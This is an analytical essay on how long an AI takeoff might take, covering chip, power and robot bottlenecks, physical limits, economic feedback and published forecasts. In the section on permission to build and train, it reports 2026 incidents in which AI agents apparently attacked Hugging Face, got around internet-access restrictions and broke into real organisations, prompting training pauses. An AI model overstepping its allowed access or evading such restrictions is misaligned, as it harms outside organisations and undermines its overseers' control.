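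On these figures, the number of EUV machines roughly doubles between the end of 2026 and 2030, which is about 19% a year. Computing per watt also appears to have been rising, by about 40% a year. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, and the record power every ten months. If AI were already using every EUV machine, new computing could grow about 1.7-fold a year at these two rates combined, well below today's 2.5-fold. Faster machines, which Patel leaves out for simplicity, would raise this somewhat.

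More money would not quickly increase the supply of EUV machines. AI companies could afford to pay ASML far more, since a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion and the three and a half EUV machines it depends on cost about $1.2 billion. But the machines depend on thousands of suppliers. One of them, the German company Zeiss, makes the mirrors, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML also builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

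Patel also says that many suppliers don't believe the forecasts for AI demand and have not tried to expand much. They could change their minds, so his figure for 2030 is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The tightest constraint has also moved several times in a few years, from chip packaging to power and data centres and now back to chips. Still, a supplier that changed its mind in 2029 could do little to increase the number of machines in 2030.

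Memory is scarce for a similar reason. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of memory, three times the number of wafers it needs of the most advanced logic. For a few years chipmakers could meet AI demand by moving production away from phones and PCs. Now Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC, which makes its chips, and the memory maker SK Hynix. Little production is left to move, so more output has to come from new factories.

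Electricity can take even longer if a company waits for the public grid. A typical power project that started up in the United States in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. AI companies often avoid the wait by generating power on site, and Patel says that Google has bought an energy company and put down deposits on turbines. He thinks power is a much simpler problem than chips, because many more firms and workers know how to supply it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in 2025 that, if past growth continued, the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, which is about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

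### Two slower loops

So far, people have done most of the work of designing chips and building factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what happens if AI takes over that work too. In the *chip technology* loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips can run more and better AI researchers, which then design better chips. In the *chip production* loop, robots build and run the chip factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them. More chips then help AI design better robots.

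| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Chance when combined with the faster loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 90% |

A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing enough chips to double the existing computing power takes about 12 months, using the doubling time of Nvidia's AI revenue as a guide. The probabilities in the table are very rough and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

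The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because fewer of its inputs stay fixed. If robots can make everything that goes into a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots makes the next doubling faster, unless scarce materials slow it down. Davidson and colleagues note that in the past new technology has more than made up for scarcity. For chip design, they rely on the high historical returns to hardware research, though they expect lower returns if only the amount of thinking increases, without more laboratories.

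This is a good argument if robots do every job in the economy, but a much weaker one if they do nearly every job. If robots could build a whole EUV machine except for the mirrors, and only a thousand people knew how to make those, production would grow no faster than the supply of mirrors. The high probability for the widest loop is also not an estimate of when robots will be good enough to start it.

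In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. AI improves at about its 2020–2024 pace for some time while industry expands, and only later reaches doubling times of months or less. In another scenario, software very quickly improves about a thousandfold, then improves more slowly until the hardware catches up. During that slowdown, people could easily conclude that the explosion was over.

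### How fast could robots build more robots?

Davidson and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to all of industry in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI to first direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and robot factories to come later. They estimate that these factories could copy themselves about once a year with today's physical technology, if mental work were fully automated.

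At that rate industry grows 2<sup>10</sup>-fold, or 1,024-fold, in a decade. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | 10 years |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 20 years |
| 5 years | 4-fold | 50 years |
| 23 years (world economy at 3% a year) | 1.3-fold | About 230 years |

The one-year figure has some support from national accounts. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industries could supply each other with more machines and materials if human labour were not scarce. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about this method, reports the same main result even with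 conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

A much simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth three years of its output, and ignore wear and tear. If robots do all the work and half of the output is invested in new machines and buildings, the economy grows by a sixth each year and doubles in four and a half years. A five-year doubling therefore takes little more than robot labor and a high rate of investment. If all of the output is invested, the economy grows by a third each year and doubles in about two and a half years. To double in one year, it would also have to get three times as much output from the same equipment, for example by running factories day and night instead of for a single shift. If people consumed part of the output, the equipment would have to be even more productive.

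Nobody has yet observed a robot industry that reproduces itself. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, with people doing most of the work. China's economy doubled about every seven years during its fastest decades. A five-year doubling would be only slightly faster than either of these, but estimates of a one-year doubling rest entirely on calculation.

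Energy may set a lower limit on the doubling time, as a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argues. To double, a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make a second set of panels and machines. Today's panels take very roughly a year to produce the energy that went into making them, so an industry powered by them could hardly double much faster than once a year. Better panels would lower this limit, and so would burning fuel for the first few doublings.

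Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and it takes five doublings for the growth rate to double, the first thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant rate. If the first doubling takes five years, the same increase takes 37 and a half years. So over the first thousandfold increase, the starting speed matters more than this kind of acceleration.

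Others doubt that industry would follow so closely behind AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that automated AI research would take AI far beyond human experts, but questions whether a shortage of skilled workers is what holds back physical technology. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to explosive economic growth and argues that most are unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks remain an open question.

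### How much room is left?

Each of these loops must eventually reach a limit. The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says software could improve by about 13 more orders of magnitude, though the estimate behind it comes to about 12. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) derives the estimate of 12 by comparing a future AI model with a human brain. A person's learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the estimate that Cotra also used. Before OpenAI had released a GPT-6, Forethought guessed that training a model of that name would take 10<sup>29</sup>. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person.

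The remaining room comes from improving on the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is of poor quality, and the brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on food. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that better data and algorithms could add another four to ten orders of magnitude. This brings the total to between nine and 15, with a midpoint of 12. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about three orders of magnitude, so at that rate 12 would allow four more jumps of the same size.

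The four to ten orders of magnitude are the weakest step, because nobody has seen a learner much more efficient than a person. The first five are also uncertain, because they measure how inefficient the first human-level AI will be, which depends on how much computation its training takes. If 10<sup>26</sup> operations were enough, about as many as the largest models of early 2025 used, these five orders of magnitude would shrink to two. Even so, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would reach a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude in about 25 years without an intelligence explosion.

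Chips have a ceiling that comes from physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. Forethought assumes that a simple calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, since two numbers go in and only one comes out. That gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the present kind of chip.

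Assuming that a calculation erases only ten bits is optimistic, because a real multiplying circuit contains hundreds of switches that discard intermediate results. If a calculation erased 1,000 bits, the remaining room for efficiency gains would fall to about 4.5 orders of magnitude. But a "reversible" computer, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit. If computing per watt keeps rising by 40% a year, present chip technology will reach its limit in about 16 years, and chips will reach Forethought's version of Landauer's limit in about 44.

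Energy sets the ceiling on chip production. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, that this share could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would leave room for about 300,000-fold growth, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's light from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

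The first factor is already out of date. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and Epoch AI says AI now uses tens of gigawatts. AI's share is therefore probably near 1% and can rise only 10- to 30-fold. The second factor is much more doubtful. Generating 3,000 times today's electricity with today's panels would require covering roughly half of the planet, including oceans, and people would presumably object long before that. If energy use grew in step with industry, an industry that doubled every year could reach that level in 12 years, and one that doubled every five years could reach it in 58.

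Forethought's upper limits on chip technology and chip production together allow computing capacity to grow by about 20 orders of magnitude, even if production can use all of the Sun's light. At today's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, capacity would reach that limit in 50 years. Even today's rate therefore can't last for a human lifetime without reversible computing or the use of other stars.

### Limits on level and limits on speed

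A ceiling on the level of AI does very little to slow growth far below it. Ord describes this with the standard equation for growth that levels off,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*<sup>2</sup>/*K*

where *A* is capability, *k* is the growth rate far from the ceiling and *K* is the ceiling. At a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. Halfway up, it is 50% slower. If the physical limits are millions of times above today's level, they have almost no effect on whether an explosion takes two years or 20.

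A limit on speed, such as the three years it takes to build a factory, slows growth from the start, however distant the ceiling, but lets capability keep rising. Davidson and colleagues think the highest conceivable speed is about 100 times the recent one, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. They point out that two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, which suggests that computing hardware of a sort, the flies' brains, can multiply that fast. This is weak evidence about chips, as they partly concede, because a fly's brain can't run any program one likes. Flies also grow by eating food that other organisms have made, while a robot industry would have to make its own parts.

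Within a few years, the supply of EUV machines and the time needed to build factories could limit how fast chip production can grow. These limits matter less to the software loop, which can run on the chips that companies already have. If an explosion depends on more hardware, they make a takeoff of months very unlikely unless AI first finds a much faster way to make chips.

Ord lists possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion, some of which could come long before the limits of energy or heat. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, would lose some unfair games and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. Resources could also run out, since the solar system has one star and expansion to others would be slow. But an explosion could stop much earlier if it reached the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or if the training data lacked some kinds of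 knowledge, such as skills that people never put into words. The first AI to improve itself might also have a flaw that its successors inherit.

The limits of neural networks and data are the hardest to estimate, and they could limit growth within a lifetime or within a few years. Ord doubts that today's methods, even with unlimited computing, would succeed at work that no one has a clear way to score. If he is right, AI could reach the limit of its training methods with almost all of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude unused. A new method might raise that limit, but the length of the takeoff would then depend on how long people or AI took to find it.

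## Could money, adoption or politics slow a takeoff?

AI companies can use more chips only if somebody pays for them, and they can build data centres and train models only where people let them. A lack of money or permission could therefore slow a takeoff before limits on chip production do. But money can also speed up a takeoff, because a company that earns more from a better model can buy more computing power for the next one.

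### The economic loop

Customers pay more for a better model, and investors put more money into the company that made it. The company spends the money on chips and data, which help it make an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly operating inside individual companies, even though AI has had little measurable effect on the whole economy.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when feedback loops make growth accelerate. Discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough by itself.

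Suppose a company has two assets, software and chips, and doubling either one multiplies the monthly additions to both by 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.5. If the stock of chips is fixed and software doubles, the company adds 1.5 times as much software each month but needs twice as much to double it again, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes 47 years. Chips would grow just as slowly if software were fixed. If both double together, the monthly additions rise by a factor of about 2.3, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling again takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little under six years.

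In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of their model, Davidson and colleagues say that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that threshold as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have been so high. In one simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years.

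These thresholds are low partly because the model lets AI's output make up for slow progress in the tasks that only people can do. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above a threshold could still take many decades to reach infinity. In the software-and-chips example, if the exponent were 0.51 instead of 0.6 and the first joint doubling took a year, reaching infinity would take 73 years, but a thousandfold gain would take only about nine.

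The economic loop may be just strong enough today to make up for a weak software loop. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the two loops, and progress accelerates if the sum is greater than 1. By their figures, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loop would have to supply the other 0.44. If the extra money went only into training compute, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to bring in about 7% more money. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8% per point.

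That would be just enough, but only if better models caused all the revenue growth. Some of it presumably came from people hearing about existing products. Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated this version of their condition, and they point out that investors, not customers, still provide most of the money laboratories spend. A company's revenue also can't keep tripling once it is a large part of the economy.

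### Running out of GDP

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, but other companies are building AI data centres too, so the total is a reasonable stand-in for AI investment. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table assumes that world output grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and that the four companies' spending keeps growing by 77% a year.

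| Year | Spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2034 | $70 trillion | 39% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 112% |

Spending would pass a tenth of world output after about five and a half years. That would be extraordinary, because the world puts about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP". According to Cunningham and colleagues, he argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever-larger investments in AI.

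Computing would still grow after that. If spending on chips could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year after inflation, while a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, the amount of new computing would grow 1.34-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, doubling every 2.4 years instead of every ten or eleven months. If AI made the economy grow faster, the limit on spending would rise too. By the time spending reached a tenth of world output, companies would be buying about 90 times as much new computing each year as they do now, if chipmakers could supply it.

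Investors could limit growth much sooner. The online post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

Revenue is still far below investment. In August 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Their combined revenue is about a seventh of the four companies' planned capital spending. If the laboratories' revenue kept tripling every year while the spending grew by 77% a year, revenue would match spending in a little under four years. That is conceivable, but it leaves little room for a bad year, since the laboratories also have to pay for staff and for running their models.

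Larger projects also take longer to plan. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each time a laboratory's stock of computing grows tenfold, building it takes a year longer. On that assumption, a cluster expected around 2030 would arrive around 2035. Laboratories could keep expanding their training runs at the old pace for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the chips, but that would leave a smaller share for experiments.

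### What slower computing would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such a slowdown. The paper uses Jones's equation for algorithmic progress but replaces research labour with the computing available for experiments. A slowdown in computing then slows progress in two ways, because the company has less to train its models with and finds better algorithms more slowly. In their model, METR's time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing. If the horizon doubles every seven months and the growth rate of computing halves, it will then double every 14 months.

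They apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. As a result, AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

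Whitfill and colleagues tested the proportional rule by comparing models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference between them comes from computing. A single relationship between computing and time horizon fitted all the models well, but it showed some signs of flattening among the largest ones. The researchers don't consider this decisive.

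Their dates are already outdated because they assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The faster AI progresses before 2028, the more of that progress comes before the slowdown.

A larger caveat is that Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software explosion by assumption, because adding researchers, human or artificial, makes no difference in their main model. Their results therefore indicate how long the delays would be if the software loop stays weak, and even in that case they find delays of years rather than lifetimes.

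### Weak links

Even if investment in AI continues and AI becomes very good at most office work, many growth economists expect the economy to speed up slowly, because the tasks machines can't do well will hold back the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2017, and Charles Jones has since developed it further.

The arithmetic is like Amdahl's law. Assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other (a ρ of −1 in the earlier formula for labour and compute). If AI makes tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy free and unlimited, total output rises by a factor of

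1 / (1 − *s*)

If software is 2% of the economy, unlimited free software makes everyone only about 2% richer. Unlimited free labour in half the economy doubles output, and a tenfold gain requires unlimited free labour in 90% of it.

The same thing happens within a single job. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly but doesn't expect this to add much to total growth in the medium term.

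Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for the same pattern in American history. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. The benefit of automating a task therefore comes mainly over time. After 20 years, a three-point gap compounds to an advantage of about 80%.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites figures from Jones's paper such as output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. But *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. At that rate the economy doubles in less than six years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation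 will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Even with weak links, the speed of growth depends largely on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Similarly, when Davidson and colleagues added bottlenecks to their own model, growth could still be explosive if automation spread fast enough.

A different reply is that the software loop needs only a few laboratories in which AI does AI research, and those laboratories can automate their own work even if hospitals and building firms are slow to adopt AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that economic growth is an effect of AI capabilities and must come after them. Using economic output to predict AI progress would be like using global temperatures to predict how much coal people will burn. AI might already have brought the world to a point of no return by the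 time growth figures changed.

This order of events seems right, but the laboratory still has weak links. Someone or something has to choose each experiment and wait for a chip to run it. Laboratories also depend on outside money. If weak links elsewhere keep customers from gaining much, sales will be lower than expected and the laboratory can afford fewer chips.

An intelligence explosion inside AI labs might also leave the economy largely unchanged for some time. In a review of growth under advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that machines that could do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if they did no research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Jones adds that weak links offer no protection against harm and may even bring it sooner, because an attacker who is superhuman only at hacking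 needs to break just one link, such as the financial system.

### What firms report

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. That productivity gain is small, adding less than half a percentage point to growth each year.

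AI models were far weaker for much of those three years, and executives may not know how much their staff use AI. The survey is still good evidence that slow adoption is delaying AI's effect on the economy. It is weaker evidence that slow adoption is leaving AI labs short of money, because a few industries that use AI heavily, such as software, can provide a lot of revenue even if most executives see no change.

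Revenue also understates how much people value AI. In online experiments, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied a total value well above what AI companies earn. In principle the companies could collect more of this value by raising prices, though competition may stop them.

### Permission to build and train

Local opposition has already stopped some data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years, but that is only about an eighth of what the four large companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. A developer who starts again elsewhere might lose a year or two. Opposition would matter much more if it spread so widely that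 developers had few places left to build.

The laboratories have also stopped some of their work, mostly after AI agents got out of control. OpenAI's pauses followed the discovery that its agents had probably carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a September incident in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

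| Delay in 2026 | Length | Chosen or forced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Chosen |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days, ending on 28 August | Chosen |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Chosen |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models in September | No end date given at the time | Chosen |
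| Developers cancel American data centres | Permanent at those sites | Forced by local opposition |

The September pause was the most serious, because OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The other pauses were too short to change the length of a takeoff much. If progress is steady, halting all research for two weeks would lose about 4% of a year's progress, and these pauses stopped only part of the companies' work. Researchers can also keep collecting ideas while training is paused, so the next run may recover some of the lost time.

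If a company pauses alone and its nearest competitor is six months behind, the pause can delay the frontier by at most six months, which gives laboratories a good reason to want an agreement. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and, eventually, global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, but neither promise limits how fast AI can advance. Later that month, President Trump said he would never "stifle" AI, and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

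Stretching a takeoff beyond a human lifetime would take far more than any of this. If AI would otherwise need five years to get from one named level to another, governments would have to hold its average pace below a sixteenth of that speed for 80 years. They could slow the supply of hardware, since only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines. But the software loop can run on chips that companies already own, so governments would also have to control how those chips were used, and keep doing so as better algorithms reduced the number needed.

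## How long do the detailed forecasts say a takeoff would take?

Forecasters have tried to combine these constraints into a single estimate. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy covers the approach to human-level AI, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what might follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for a very short takeoff in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with dates. In September 2026 Alan Chan and more than 20 co-authors published a warning, which GovAI summarises. Vladimir Nesov's August 2026 post, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, gives the slowest of these forecasts.

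| Forecast | Start | End | Duration or probability | Constraints considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Median 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of 0.8 to 12.5 | Chips, money, tasks AI can't yet do |
| Aschenbrenner in Situational Awareness, 2024 | AI can do the work of AI researchers | 100,000-fold gain from better algorithms | A year or less | Experimental compute, hard-to-automate tasks, scarcer ideas |
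| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | One year | Mainly software progress |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI could fully automate AI research | One year later | 60% chance that over three years of progress fit in | Scarcer ideas, limits of efficiency, no extra chips |
| Chan and co-authors, via GovAI, 2026 | Automated AI research | Not specified | Years of progress in "months or less" | Scarcer ideas, hard-to-automate tasks, hardware |
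| Nesov in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, 2026 | AI builds its own successors (2028–2032) | A fast software takeoff is possible (2044–2050) | About 16 to 18 years at most | Training time, chips, factories, robots |

Some of these periods come one after another. The period in Davidson's 2023 forecast ends at about the point where the period in his forecast with Houlden starts, so someone could accept both forecasts and expect the first period to last three years and the second to last one more.

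### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 method treats takeoff as a journey:

takeoff time ≈ distance / average speed

The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could do every cognitive task than AI that could do 20% of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. He said the evidence, from biology and earlier AI systems, only weakly supports any particular number.

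The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run, through better algorithms, cheaper computing and higher spending. Davidson estimated that without any help from AI, it would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, slowing to 0.4 once companies could no longer give the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, growing by 4 orders of magnitude would take eight years.

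His full economic model changes this answer several times. Modelling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, lengthens the takeoff to 12 years. The largest change comes from letting AI do part of the research on software and chips and raise the economic output that pays for training, which cuts the takeoff to five years. Davidson then ran the model many times with randomly chosen inputs. The median falls to about four years when the runs account for the fact that the distance can't be very large if human-level AI is easy to train. It falls to about three when they also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

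The model ignores delays in training and deploying AI, as well as sudden jumps in capability. Davidson used his judgement to adjust for both, which left his median at three years but widened the range. He gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than four months and another 10% to one of more than 20 years. He also guessed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year. When he wrote, software efficiency was doubling about once a year, and he expected human-level AI to speed up software research more than tenfold. If progress also sped up tenfold, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold gain.

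Some of these inputs are out of date. By 2025 Davidson and Eth thought that software efficiency was doubling every six months, and Davidson has since estimated one of the delays the model left out, in his note on retraining. The model's median date for human-level AI, 2043, is much later than most of the dates in the 2026 forecasts below. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, snewman, an early reader, considered his views mostly compatible with Davidson's but expected self-improvement to have less effect and takeoff to be slower.

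It isn't clear whether the takeoff period in Davidson's forecast has started. He estimated that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, or about $500 billion for each 1% of tasks. In August 2026 the annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic together came to a little over $100 billion, equivalent to about 0.2% of tasks. The true percentage could be far higher, because Davidson's measure covers what AI could do if firms spent a year adapting to it, and revenue reflects only what customers already buy.

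### After AI research is automatic

Davidson and Houlden measure from the point when AI could fully automate AI research, and they assume that only software improves. In their simulation, the explosion depends on how much automation speeds up research at first, the returns to further research, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency.

The initial speed-up can matter a great deal even if progress then slows down. Suppose software doubled in efficiency every six months before automation, and automation makes research ten times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 18 days. With returns of 0.7 and no duplicated effort, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but about seven still fit into the first year. At the old pace, six doublings would have taken three years. If automation makes research only three times as fast, fewer than four doublings fit into the first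 year.

Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of "current AI progress" into one year, but current progress comes partly from adding chips. Effective compute has recently grown 12- to 15-fold a year. If the standard is three years of growth at that rate, software alone would have to provide 11 or 12 doublings, and even the tenfold speed-up in the example falls short unless the returns are higher.

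Aschenbrenner's forecast also sounds more extreme than it is because of its units. He claims that automated researchers could fit a decade of *algorithmic* progress into a year or less. At his figure of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a 100,000-fold gain. Effective compute, which counts chips as well as algorithms, has recently been growing fast enough to achieve the same gain in four to five years. Davidson used this gain to define a software explosion, and gave one a 10–40% chance despite compute bottlenecks. The two have similar events in mind, but Aschenbrenner is much more confident.

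Aschenbrenner gets his number by estimating how many AI researchers the chips of 2027 could run. His estimate is perhaps 100 million human equivalents, soon working at many times human speed, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He assumes that this millionfold rise in research effort makes progress only ten times as fast, because the researchers have to share the chips for experiments. Even that speed-up would require them to use the chips ten times as efficiently. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computation needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. In Davidson's formula for labour and compute, a tenfold speed-up from a million times the labour corresponds to a ρ of about −0.3, well within the range economists dispute.

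But progress that starts ten times as fast may not stay that fast for a year. If a millionfold rise in effort produces a tenfold speed-up, the elasticity λ is only about one-sixth. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI workforce can offset. Progress in the first year is about two orders of magnitude instead of five, and all five take about 12 years. Aschenbrenner partly answers this by arguing that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If this fully cancels the growing difficulty, progress stays ten times as fast and his one-year estimate is about right. He thinks the evidence favours acceleration, but accepts that it can't continue indefinitely.

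### A start date that keeps moving

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. When the scenario was published in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff would start in late 2027, almost a year later than in the scenario, and last about a year and a half, until mid-2029. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. They also expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly, which would lengthen the takeoff unless help from AI made up for it.

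Their group, the AI Futures Project, has changed its forecast of when a takeoff would start much more than its forecast of how long it would last. It published a new model in December 2025, and Kokotajlo then said his own prediction was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for AI that writes software almost unaided and July 2034 for superintelligence. The older model relied heavily on software progress, while the new one allows for shortages of power, data centres and chips.

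The new model's median dates for the start and end of takeoff are three years and two months apart, but that may not be its median takeoff length. For example, a forecast might include three equally likely futures. Automated coding arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2029 in the first, in 2031 and 2041 in the second, and in 2040 and 2041 in the third. The median dates are 2031 and 2041, ten years apart, but the median takeoff is one year because it lasts one year in two of the three futures.

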